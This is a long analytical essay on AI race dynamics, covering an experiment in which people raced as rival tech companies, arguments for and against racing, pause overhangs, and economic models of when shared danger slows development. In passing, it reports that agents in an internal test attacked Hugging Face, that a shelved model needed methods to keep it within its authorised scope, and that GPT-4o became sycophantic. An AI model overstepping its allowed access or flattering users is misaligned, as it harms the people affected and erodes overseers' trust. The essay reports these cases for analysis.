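In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They paired participants online and asked each to play a technology company. Their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe development also paid more immediately. An unsafe player earned 2.4 units against a safe rival, who earned 0.6. Each earned 2 if both were unsafe and 1 if both were safe. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

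Anyone who won or tied could still suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of their choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the condition. In the 90 percent condition, someone who made three unsafe choices in nine rounds faced a 30 percent risk.

These rules give players a strong incentive to choose unsafely even when the danger is high. With a maximum risk of 90 percent, two players who always chose safely for nine rounds would earn 59 units each, while two who always chose unsafely could expect about 7 each. But a player who made a single unsafe choice against an always-safe rival would win outright and could expect about 99 units.

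From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The researchers had predicted a difference between 60 and 90 percent but found practically none (0.03 standard deviations). They had also predicted that people's willingness to gamble would matter, but it did not. The 10 percent condition, which they added later, differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation.

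The results about rivalry come from unplanned analyses. In the two most detailed models, a rival's unsafe choice raised the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round by a factor of 1.8 to 1.9, enough to turn a 50 percent chance into about 65 percent. The planned analysis, which allows for lasting differences between pairs, found a weaker link that narrowly missed statistical significance.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If both players had been safe in the previous round, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third in one of the two detailed models, but the effect was not significant in the other. If both had been unsafe, the estimated effect reversed, and players who were ahead were somewhat more likely to take risks.

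A 20-minute game with a bonus of at most £5 cannot show how far a company would go with billions of dollars at stake. The experiment also had no condition without a rival, so it cannot show that rivalry itself made people less careful. The setback hit only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hit everyone. The finding most likely to apply outside the game is that people copy their rivals, as they do in other repeated dilemmas. If it does, restraint can spread as well as recklessness, and the first company's behavior affects the risks its rivals take as well as the danger it creates itself.

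### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the best-known arguments for racing in June 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to compress decades of military progress into a few years. He compares the advantage this would give to that of the American-led coalition in the Gulf War, which had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years and destroyed Iraq's army in a 100-hour ground war, losing 292 people to Iraq's 20,000 to 50,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons, and that a few months might be enough in a fast intelligence explosion.

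He also thinks that China could catch up by building more power stations, making adequate chips and stealing American algorithms. If it won, its rulers could use obedient AI police and soldiers to make their power permanent.

Aschenbrenner takes the danger of losing control of AI seriously and sees a lead over rivals as the way to deal with it. A country two years ahead could "cash in" part of its lead to work on alignment, but one only two months ahead would have no time to spare. He calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". Governments worried enough to want one, he argues, would also realise that being months behind could mean being behind forever, so the warnings that convinced them of the danger would also give them a reason to race.

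The idea that a lead provides a safety margin is the strongest part of Aschenbrenner's case, since even people who dread an accident can accept it. But a lead adds to safety only if the leader gives up some of it by slowing down. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and Aschenbrenner's example of a useful delay is six months, so following his advice would use up nearly all of the American lead. China can also apply his reasoning, and the two countries cannot both have a comfortable lead at the same time.

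The US government puts less weight on the danger. Its 2025 AI Action Plan calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". When reporters asked Trump in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, he said "whoever wins AI wins", according to Business Day's *Trump dismisses ‘very negative forces’ warning over AI risks* (2026). He said critics were raising things that "won't happen", and later called the warnings "a hoax". Mejor Informado's *Trump ignora llamados a frenar la IA y prioriza la competencia* interprets his position to mean that the US must win before it can deal with the risks. Aschenbrenner's order of events is similar, but he worries about what happens along the way.

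The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that Sacks, by then Trump's former AI adviser, told companies frightened by their own models to slow down without asking anyone's permission. He said they had a selfish reason to do so, because they could be liable for a damaging cyberattack. If he is right, a careful company needs no help from the government. But in a prisoner's dilemma, a player who holds back alone does worst, and liability changes that only if it makes racing expensive enough.

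### Whether racing serves the racer

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race is bad even for the winner. They list five ways AI could cause a catastrophe, and solving alignment would directly address only one, a takeover by misaligned systems. The other four are misuse by the people who control AGI, a war started by a rival to stop its development, societal collapse after repeated shocks, and a gradual handover of power to obedient machines. A race also leaves less time for research, since doubling the speed of development halves the time researchers have to study each level of capability before the next arrives.

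They also doubt that being first brings domination. A one-generation lead may not be enough, and a rival could steal the winner's model or sabotage its data centres. But if leads are worth so little, rivals have less reason to go to war over them, which weakens the argument about preventive war.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply to Aschenbrenner that a race carries three risks: the United States might lose, the race might start a war, or humanity might lose control of the winning system. They object that his plan assumes China would not attack first and that Washington would use its lead to make AI safe, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would do so. They add that an American monopoly could help a dictator at home. They are less sure about war, because they find it hard to imagine one nuclear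 power attacking another over research that looks harmless.

The hardest case for both papers is a rival who will race regardless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on it, because they think no rival is that certain to race. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe that destroys both countries is 20 percent if only the rival races and 30 percent if both do. A country that holds back loses the race unless there is a catastrophe, while one that races has an even chance of winning. If a catastrophe costs 100 units and defeat costs L, the expected losses are:

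- holding back: 20 + 0.8L
- racing: 30 + 0.35L

Racing is better if L is above about 22, meaning that defeat is more than about 22 percent as bad as the catastrophe. If the second racer adds only 2 percentage points of risk instead of 10, the threshold falls to about 5. Racing can therefore serve a country's interests when the danger is already high and joining adds little to it. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials who see defeat as unacceptable might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control, as people did with nuclear war when they said "Better dead than Red".

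The case against racing is much stronger if the rival has not decided whether to race, because racing then gives it a reason to do so. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum saw no true race to AGI. They noted that governments were investing little in frontier models, researchers still moved between countries, and developers published the weights of many leading models. Rendall and colleagues add that China's public conduct does not look like an attempt to reach superintelligence first, and that Washington has let Nvidia sell China advanced H200 chips under certain conditions. This evidence is reassuring but not strong, because a government would have reasons to hide that it was racing, and one that was not racing could start quickly.

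Both papers are mainly about states, but a company can profit from being first without military domination. Business Day points out that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares in September, when each new capability could help justify more investment. Even if every government decided that racing was a mistake, the companies would still have a reason to hurry.

### The Manhattan Project

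In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. The original Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows that fear of a rival can start a race and that the race may continue after the fear ends.

Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938. The following summer, the refugee physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that such research could lead to extremely powerful bombs and that Germany might be pursuing it. By 1942, German officials had concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and that same year the American project began on a huge scale.

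In November 1944, Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg that convinced them Germany had no bomb and was not close to one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project the next month, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Americans tested their first bomb in July. By then the project had other justifications. The war with Japan continued, the government had spent nearly $2 billion, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. Szilard, who had done much to start the project, petitioned the same month against using the bomb on Japan without first offering the country public terms of surrender.

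The American effort also helped create a real competitor. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing research on fission. He inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb and urged Stalin to build one too. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project.

The original decision was not foolish, because the Americans could not know in 1939 that Germany would fail, and a Nazi bomb would have been a terrible thing to risk. Their mistake, if they made one, was having no plan for what to do if Germany turned out not to be racing. A crash programme for AI would need such a plan even more, because AI models, unlike a half-built bomb, bring in revenue at every stage.

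### Founding a safer competitor

Several frontier developers exist partly because their founders worried about who would otherwise lead. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015, fearing that Google would control the most powerful AI. Amodei and other OpenAI employees left and founded Anthropic in 2021, largely over safety. Musk started xAI in 2023 as an alternative to OpenAI and Google. In 2024, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence.

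Each founder could reasonably argue that powerful AI was coming anyway and that someone careful should build it, but each also added a competitor. OpenAI was founded out of worry about Google, and it gave Google a reason to speed up. Aschenbrenner recalls that Google seemed far behind when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 but was putting up "a very serious fight" a year and a half later.

More companies also make it more likely that at least one will be careless. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of skipping a precaution with fatal results, the chance that at least one does is 19 percent with two companies and 41 percent with five. A safer newcomer can still reduce the total danger if it draws staff and customers away from riskier companies or, as Amodei hopes, persuades those companies to copy its precautions. Nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic.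 Its delays in 2026 suggest that it is more cautious than the other leading companies, but the arrival of new companies has not slowed the field.

OpenAI's 2018 charter included an unusual way out of this problem, a promise to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first and start assisting it. Such a promise could end a race between two developers if they agreed on which of them was ahead and whether that one was safety-conscious.

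### How rivals and governments received the calls for pacing

Amodei's rivals quickly agreed with him in September. Altman promised to match his commitment to independent evaluators, which fits the experiment's finding that players copy one another. The Straits Times reports that Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also agreed. Rendall and colleagues note that in August Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

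These statements do not show whether Google, Meta or xAI slowed their training when Anthropic and OpenAI did. Agreeing commits a company to very little, as Musk had shown with the 2023 letter. Anthropic and OpenAI at least published dates and reasons for their delays.

China's government gave its developers little encouragement to join in. The foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. At a summit of the BRICS countries in New Delhi, Xi Jinping instead called for open-source development and sharing, and mentioned a proposed global pact on AI governance. Openness would suit China while it is behind, because it has more to learn from shared methods than the leader does.

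*Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Chinese state media called the proposal an American containment strategy, while Trump called it a conspiracy that benefits China. Both complaints can make sense, depending on who slows down. Trump's fits a slowdown by the United States alone, which would shrink its lead. The Chinese complaint fits a slowdown in which both countries halve their pace, because China would need 13 months instead of six and a half to reach today's American level and would still be behind then. European governments said that halting AI was not an option, though Amodei had asked for a slower pace, not a halt.

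John Strand, who owns a security company, argues in TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier* that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will too. He compares AI development to the nuclear arms race, in which rivals began to discuss limits once the consequences became serious enough. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first treaty limiting nuclear tests in 1963, 14 years after the first Soviet bomb and less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis.

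## Other reasons why danger may speed development

Danger can speed up AI development even without a race between countries or companies. Defenders may want a stronger model to protect themselves. Research meant to make a model safe may also make it easier to sell. Progress may build up during a pause and arrive all at once when the pause ends, and delay may prolong dangers that better technology would remove.

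### Demand for defence

Attacks that use AI make their targets want AI too. Altman gave cyber threats as one reason to keep building smarter models, and Hugging Face needed AI agents to understand the July attack within hours.

In 2026, the two leading developers gave defenders early access to models they considered too dangerous to release in full. For about four months, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos from the public but let selected organisations use it, through Project Glasswing, to find and fix flaws in their software. OpenAI limited Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers and, according to the model's launch page, plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

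These programmes mainly changed who got access to models that already existed, and Anthropic gave up months of wider sales. The programmes could still speed up the development of later models, because the head start they give defenders is temporary. At the recent pace, four months of early access gives defenders a model with about twice the time horizon of the ones attackers can use. But Chinese developers are only months behind, and several of them publish their weights. To keep defenders ahead once these developers catch up, an American developer needs another, stronger model, which would be just as useful to anyone who stole it.

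This reasoning holds only if defenders need more capable AI, and often they need something else. When commercial models' safeguards blocked Hugging Face's requests in July, it needed permission more than a smarter model. After the December warning about encryption, organisations needed existing standards rather than new AI. And a model that finds a thousand flaws does not speed up defence much if the same few engineers have to check every repair. Nobody has published figures on how much of the developers' investment comes from defenders' demand, so the case that this demand has already sped up frontier development rests on what executives say.

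### Safety research that sells

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is the best-known example of safety research with commercial value. People compare pairs of a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict which output people will prefer, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second scores highly. Christiano, Leike and colleagues published the method in 2017, partly as a way to give AI goals that are hard to write down. With about 900 comparisons, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip.

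In 2022, OpenAI researchers led by Long Ouyang applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to GPT-3. People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. For the full-sized model, the additional training used less than 2 percent as much computing power as pretraining. OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT, whose success brought in customers and gave Google a reason to hurry.

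Paul Christiano, who led the original work, argued in 2023 that RLHF had sped up AI only modestly. He said developers could have made models nearly as useful by training them to imitate good answers, and that someone would soon have developed RLHF anyway for the commercial reward. He added that avoiding RLHF would have hidden how capable models already were, so progress would have come later but more abruptly. He was defending his own research, but his point about imitation is good. A safety method speeds up development only to the extent that it arrives earlier than it otherwise would have.

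More recent cases show the same overlap. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too sycophantic, a failure that safety researchers study and customers complain about. A method that kept the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra within its authorised scope would make the model safer and bring forward its release. Chen and colleagues' work with automated researchers suggests that such fixes may be getting cheap, though so far only for small models.

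Other safety work mostly slows a company down. OpenAI's new monitoring uses computing power, and a better test for dangerous abilities may give a developer a reason to wait. The overlap is therefore strongest for research that makes a model do what its user asks and weakest for research that looks for faults the user would never notice. Companies have good reason to pay for the first kind themselves, so public and charitable money probably does more good and speeds up development less when it funds the second.

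### Progress stored up during a pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) lists ways a pause could backfire. One is an *overhang*, in which chips and algorithms keep improving while training stops, so capability jumps when the pause ends. The world would also have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems first.

How large the leap is depends on what else stops. Suppose that the computing power available for training grows fourfold a year and software threefold, close to the rates Cunningham and colleagues use, and that capability is proportional to the two multiplied together. Without a pause, it would grow 12-fold in a year. Suppose also that people's capacity to check AI doubles each year as long as safety research continues. A one-year pause in training then has these results:

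| What continues during the pause | Leap when it ends | Lasting delay | Capability relative to checking, if safety research continues | The same, if safety research stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and software | 12-fold | None | 6 times as high | 12 times as high |
| Chips only | 4-fold | 5.3 months | 2 times as high | 4 times as high |
| Software only | 3-fold | 6.7 months | 1.5 times as high | 3 times as high |
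| Neither | None | 12 months | Half as high | Unchanged |

Without any pause, capability relative to checking would also be six times as high after a year. So a pause that stops only training leaves people no further behind than no pause would, if safety research continues at its usual speed. But that research may slow, because researchers would have no newer models to study. If checking grew by half instead of doubling, the pause would leave capability relative to checking eight times as high instead of six.

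The first row is an extreme case, because developers need large experiments to find out which ideas work, and a company that can't train new models has less reason to buy chips. A developer also doesn't have to use everything it has stored all at once. A law could let capability rise in steps after a pause, with tests in between, though a company that had fallen behind would press to skip the tests.

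The pauses of 2026 were too short for much of a leap to build up. At these rates, even a six-week stop to training would produce a leap of only about a third. The danger is greater over a long pause, and Bostrom mentions that dangerous models could eventually run on consumer hardware, where nobody could govern them. If software kept improving threefold a year for ten years, training a model of a given ability would take about 1/59,000 as much computing power. A long pause would therefore have to cover research as well as training, which would make it much harder to enforce.

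### Trammell and Aschenbrenner on leaving danger behind

Two years before the calls for pacing, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argued that people who care about humanity's long-term survival should usually want faster technological progress. Their simplest model contains only state hazard. The hazard δ depends on the level of technology A, and all technologies advance together. Cumulative risk X is the hazard added up over time, which they rewrite as a sum over levels of technology:

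X = ∫ δ(A_t) dt = ∫ (δ(A) / Ȧ) dA

Ȧ is the speed of progress, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is e^(−X). Faster progress means less time at each dangerous level. If humanity has to pass through levels with a hazard of 1 percent a year, its chance of surviving them is 82 percent if this takes 20 years and 90 percent if it takes 10. If progress stops at a dangerous level, the hazard continues indefinitely and catastrophe is eventually certain.

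*Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a discussion of an earlier version of the paper, includes the objection that speeding through is probably no longer worthwhile if the peak of risk is high enough. The model does not support this objection when the goal is to survive indefinitely, but the answer can change over a limited period. Suppose that going forward means a 50 percent chance of catastrophe this century and safety afterwards, while stopping means a hazard of 0.1 percent a year forever. Stopping would lead to catastrophe sooner or later, but it gives a 90 percent chance of surviving the next hundred years and better odds than going forward for almost seven hundred. Stopping is therefore the better choice for someone who cares mainly about their grandchildren, but not for someone who cares equally about people in a million years.

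The hazard also has to fall eventually, or no speed will save anyone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's reason to expect this is that safety is a luxury. In their second model, a planner consumes a share x of what technology makes possible and gives up the rest to reduce the hazard:

δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1

At first people are poor and accept every risky technology, so the hazard rises. As they get richer, additional consumption improves their lives less and they have more to lose, so they spend more on safety and the hazard falls. Economists call such a rise and fall a *Kuznets curve*. Humanity can avoid catastrophe only if the value of additional consumption falls fast enough (γ > 1 in the model). At γ = 1, where doubling consumption always adds the same amount of wellbeing, the hazard falls too slowly and catastrophe is still certain.

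Speed matters rather little in their own example, which sets γ at 1.5 and today's hazard at 0.1 percent a year, and gives humanity a 65 percent chance of surviving from now on. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

#### What reverses their advice

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a case in which faster progress is fatal. Technology makes the world more dangerous, while safety improves with the calendar and nobody can hurry it:

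δ = A · (1 + t)^(−2), where A = (1 + t)^k

With no technological progress (k = 0), X is 1 and the chance of survival is 37 percent. At k = 0.5, X is 2 and the chance falls to 14 percent. At k = 1.5, X is infinite and nobody survives. This closely resembles AI outpacing human management, where the safety threshold rises at a rate that doesn't depend on the frontier. The argument for haste therefore depends on whether speeding up AI development also speeds up progress on safety.

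Step hazard can reverse the advice too. If the hazard depends on Ȧ^ζ, the speed of progress doesn't affect total risk when ζ = 1, since each new technology is equally risky whenever it arrives. When ζ is above 1, introducing several technologies at once is more dangerous than introducing them in turn, so faster progress raises total risk. A planner who responds well can raise this threshold from 1 to 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 3 if β and γ are both 2. But that result relies on safety measures that protect against several dangers at once, as testing sewage for new diseases does. The result is less plausible for alignment work, where each new model may need its own tests.

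In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is "typically positive and may easily be high", though not necessarily unlimited. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog, faster growth increases step hazard if danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. The blog nonetheless takes the paper to mean that risk "is outrun", and the newsletter article *AI acceleration* uses the paper to present faster AI as the solution to AI risk.

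That goes further than Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, which studies an acceleration of technology as a whole. A frontier AI developer that doubles its pace does not also double the pace of vaccine production or lawmaking. They also say their paper does not argue against regulating risky technology, because growth makes people safer in their model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner. If the AI industry used the paper to resist regulation, it would block much of what makes faster growth safer in the model. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that if AI comes to run the economy, it may underestimate the danger of growth because its values became fixed before anyone recognised that danger.

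### Jones on growth and extinction

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asked how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting in return for faster growth. In the working-paper version, Jones (2023) supposes that AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction for each year of use. Society should continue as long as

δ · v(c) ≤ g

where g is the growth rate, δ the yearly risk and v(c) the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States, v(c) is about 6. With these numbers, people should stop when it reaches 10.

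If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption (γ = 1), v(c) reaches 10 only when people are 55 times as rich, which takes 40 years and involves a one-in-three chance of extinction. At γ = 2, people stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have accepted a 4 percent risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, they should never start at either value of γ, because v(c) is already above the new limit of 5. Jones says that he made up both risk figures, so the main finding is how much the answer depends on the assumptions.

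A second model calculates the highest risk worth taking in a single gamble at the start. It also allows for medical progress, with the yearly death rate falling from 1 to 0.5 percent.

| γ | 10 percent growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10 percent growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At γ = 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies little risk, because consumption can improve a life only so much. Longer lives justify far more risk, since dying of cancer and dying in a catastrophe are the same loss to the person who dies. Jones counts future people as well as those alive now, but gives less weight to later years. Giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk if AI brings only wealth, but raises it above 90 percent if AI also halves the death rate, because so many future people would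 live longer.

This last result assumes that a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. Many would disagree, since humanity can recover from losing 10 percent of its population. Jones acknowledges this, and that he leaves out the possibility of making AI safer by waiting. Houlden's *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists* added this possibility to the model. The original code had missed the best solutions, and a correction in August 2025 showed that some pauses were worthwhile after all.

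### Bostrom on people alive today

Waiting is the main subject of Bostrom's paper, which counts only people who already exist. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. People alive today can expect about 40 more years on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it at once then increases life expectancy if

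(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. The inequality holds for any x below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

The 97 percent figure compares launching now with never launching, so it does not mean Bostrom thinks such a risk is acceptable. If safety research lowers the risk over time, waiting is better as long as each year of research lowers it enough to make up for the deaths during that year. A life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a death rate of about 2.5 percent a year, so each year of waiting has to lower the risk by about 2.5 percentage points, or somewhat less when a launch would probably fail anyway.

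Someone who cares only about humanity's survival would ask for much less. If the existing hazard is 0.1 percent a year, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, and a successful superintelligence would remove it, waiting is worthwhile for an improvement of about a tenth of a percentage point. Starting from a 50 percent risk and ignoring any discount for later years, the best times to wait are:

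| Yearly fall in the risk, as a share of what remains | Counting only the lifespans of existing people | Counting only humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | 170 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 38 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 3.1 years |

The left-hand column matches Bostrom's finding that both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. When progress is slow, people die during a wait that adds little safety, and when it is fast, a short wait brings most of the benefit. But if only survival matters, slow progress is a reason to wait far longer. Bostrom does not dispute this, and notes that he found in earlier work that even very long delays could be best if future generations counted.

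More realistic assumptions can shift his answer towards an earlier or a later launch. Caring less about distant years favours a later launch if the launch would only make life longer, but can favour an earlier one if it would also make life much better. Reluctance to gamble with one's life is a reason to wait, while giving priority to the old, the sick and the poor is a reason to launch sooner, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. If a treatment for ageing came first, it could be reasonable to wait for decades.

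Bostrom also expects safety to improve rapidly once researchers have the finished system to study, and more slowly after that. For many settings of his model, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full use, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". On this view, danger is a reason to hurry, because the most useful safety work cannot begin until the dangerous system exists. Amodei's claim that researchers could do little with a pause in 2023 is a milder version of the same idea.

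The plan depends on separating building a system from using it, which looks optimistic after the break-ins during tests in 2026. A company that hurries to build a system but doesn't release it may already have taken much of the risk. The plan also requires someone to hold back a finished superintelligence while rivals approach the same point. Bostrom accepts that the ideal timing may be unachievable and draws no policy recommendations from it.

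In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, nevertheless calls *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* accelerationist and its position abhorrent. A commenter on the paper predicted that people would quote its surgery comparison as general support for acceleration and forget the assumptions. Bostrom replied that he would not, all things considered, endorse a view that counts only existing people, but that it could be part of a more plausible view.

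His calculation may be a better description of how leaders behave than of how they should. Voters and officials rarely give much weight to people who will live in a thousand years, and an elderly leader has more to gain from an early launch than a child does. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that people who value only their own survival should accept larger risks than would be best for humanity. It warns that sharing safety techniques may not always reduce the danger, because such people may launch sooner if their system is safer.

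## Models of when shared danger slows a race

Calculations about the best time to launch usually assume a single decision-maker. In a race, several developers each choose their own pace, and the best choice for each depends on what the others do. Economists look for an *equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own. The risk of a catastrophe that would ruin every developer gives them all a reason to be careful, but the size of the danger alone doesn't determine whether they slow down.

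### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016) presents an early model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random ability, c, between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI then works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Ability decides most races when μ is large, but when μ is small, a team can greatly improve its chance of finishing first by choosing a lower s.

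A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e measures *enmity*. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how able anyone is, including itself. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e to it. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it has only made its own AI more dangerous, which costs it ε/n on average. The gain and the loss balance at

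s = μ/(e·n)

or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. More teams and more enmity therefore make the race more dangerous, while a greater role for skill makes it safer.

If every team knows every team's ability, the ablest one always wins, but it can afford only as much safety as its lead allows. With a lead of Δ over the next team, it chooses s = Δ/e, up to complete safety. A close race is then very dangerous. With e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

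| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, ignorance is always the safest of the three information conditions, though it helps much less when there are many teams. Reducing the enmity between teams helps more. Halving it lowers the risk for five ignorant teams from 60 to 20 percent.

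Adding teams can lower the risk. If each team knows only its own ability, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is about 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five.

In this model, each team chooses its safety level once, and the race ends when one team finishes. A team cannot slow down in response to a rival slowing down, so the model leaves out the most hopeful possibility, that rivals hold back because they see each other doing so.

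### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, includes that possibility. At every moment, each of two firms chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). The safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. A disaster can happen only when the capability frontier is above the threshold, and the hazard may grow with the distance between them. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

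A firm's profit rises with its own capability, at rate α, and falls with its rival's, at a smaller rate β. Profits grow by α − β a year if both firms race, and by g(α − β) a year if both keep exactly to the threshold.

Take the simplest case, in which the hazard is a constant λ₀ anywhere above the threshold. Let r be the rate at which firms discount future profits. For two firms that start level at the threshold, each unit of current profit is then worth

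- pacing together: 1 / (r − g(α − β))
- racing together: 1 / (r + λ₀ − (α − β))

Pacing is worth more when λ₀ > (1 − g)(α − β).

Suppose g = 0.6 and α − β = 0.10. Profits then grow by 10 percent a year if firms race and by 6 percent if they pace, so both firms do better by pacing together if the hazard is above 4 percent a year. This cutoff depends on the speed of safety progress but not on the discount rate. At g = 0.8 the cutoff is 2 percent, because pacing firms give up less growth.

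A hazard of 4 percent a year is very high, adding up to a one-in-three chance of disaster over ten years. The firms in the model would accept a hazard just below that because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they also cared about the harm to everyone else. Self-interested firms might hold back only when the danger reached a level that most people would find intolerable.

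#### Why firms may race when both would rather pace

The 4 percent cutoff shows which outcome is better for the two firms, but not which one they will reach. Below the cutoff, racing is the only equilibrium. A firm that races can never fall behind a rival that starts level with it, so it gets at least as much as it would if both raced, and pacing offers less.

Above the cutoff, pacing becomes an equilibrium, but racing may remain one too. If a firm is slightly ahead, at the threshold, and its rival races no matter what, slowing down to g lets the leader escape the hazard for a while but reduces its profit growth by (1 − g)α. The rival's progress hurts the leader equally whether or not it slows down, so slowing down alone is worthwhile only if λ₀ > (1 − g)α. This condition is stricter than λ₀ > (1 − g)(α − β), because a firm that slows down together with its rival also suffers less from the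 rival's progress.

With α = 0.25 and β = 0.15, the second cutoff is 10 percent a year:

| Hazard above the threshold | Better for both firms | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4% a year | Racing | Racing only |
| 4% to 10% a year | Pacing | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 10% a year | Pacing | Pacing only |

In the middle range, each firm does best by matching its rival, as in a stag hunt, so an agreement could do the most good here. It would need little enforcement because neither firm would gain by breaking it if the other responded by racing.

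Even where pacing is an equilibrium, firms may not pace if they start too far above the threshold. The hazard continues during a pause, and the firms lose growth while they wait for safety to catch up. With a discount rate of 15 percent and a hazard of 5 percent, two level firms would pause only if the wait were shorter than about a year. With a hazard of 8 percent, they would wait up to three years. If safety needed longer than that to catch up, they would keep racing. Shared danger therefore restrains firms near the threshold better than firms far beyond it, so a government that hopes to rely on their self-interest should not wait long.

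### Hidden progress

In a second version of the model, each firm's new AI systems stay hidden from its rival for L years before deployment. A firm that starts racing gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival notices. The rival then races too, but never closes the gap. If the hazard is in the middle range, pacing therefore lasts only when L is short enough.

How short the delay must be depends heavily on the hazard. With the figures above, firms can sustain pacing at a hazard of 5 percent if models stay hidden for less than about 23 months. At 4.5 percent, the limit is about 11 months. Below 4 percent, firms can't sustain pacing even with a tiny delay, and above 10 percent, they can sustain it with any delay. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to an embedded evaluator such as METR.

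This version assumes that an AI model earns money and creates danger only once a firm deploys it. The assumption about danger looks wrong, because the attack on Hugging Face came from agents in an internal test. If undeployed models are dangerous too, a firm that races in secret faces the danger before it earns anything. This makes cheating less tempting but more harmful when it happens.

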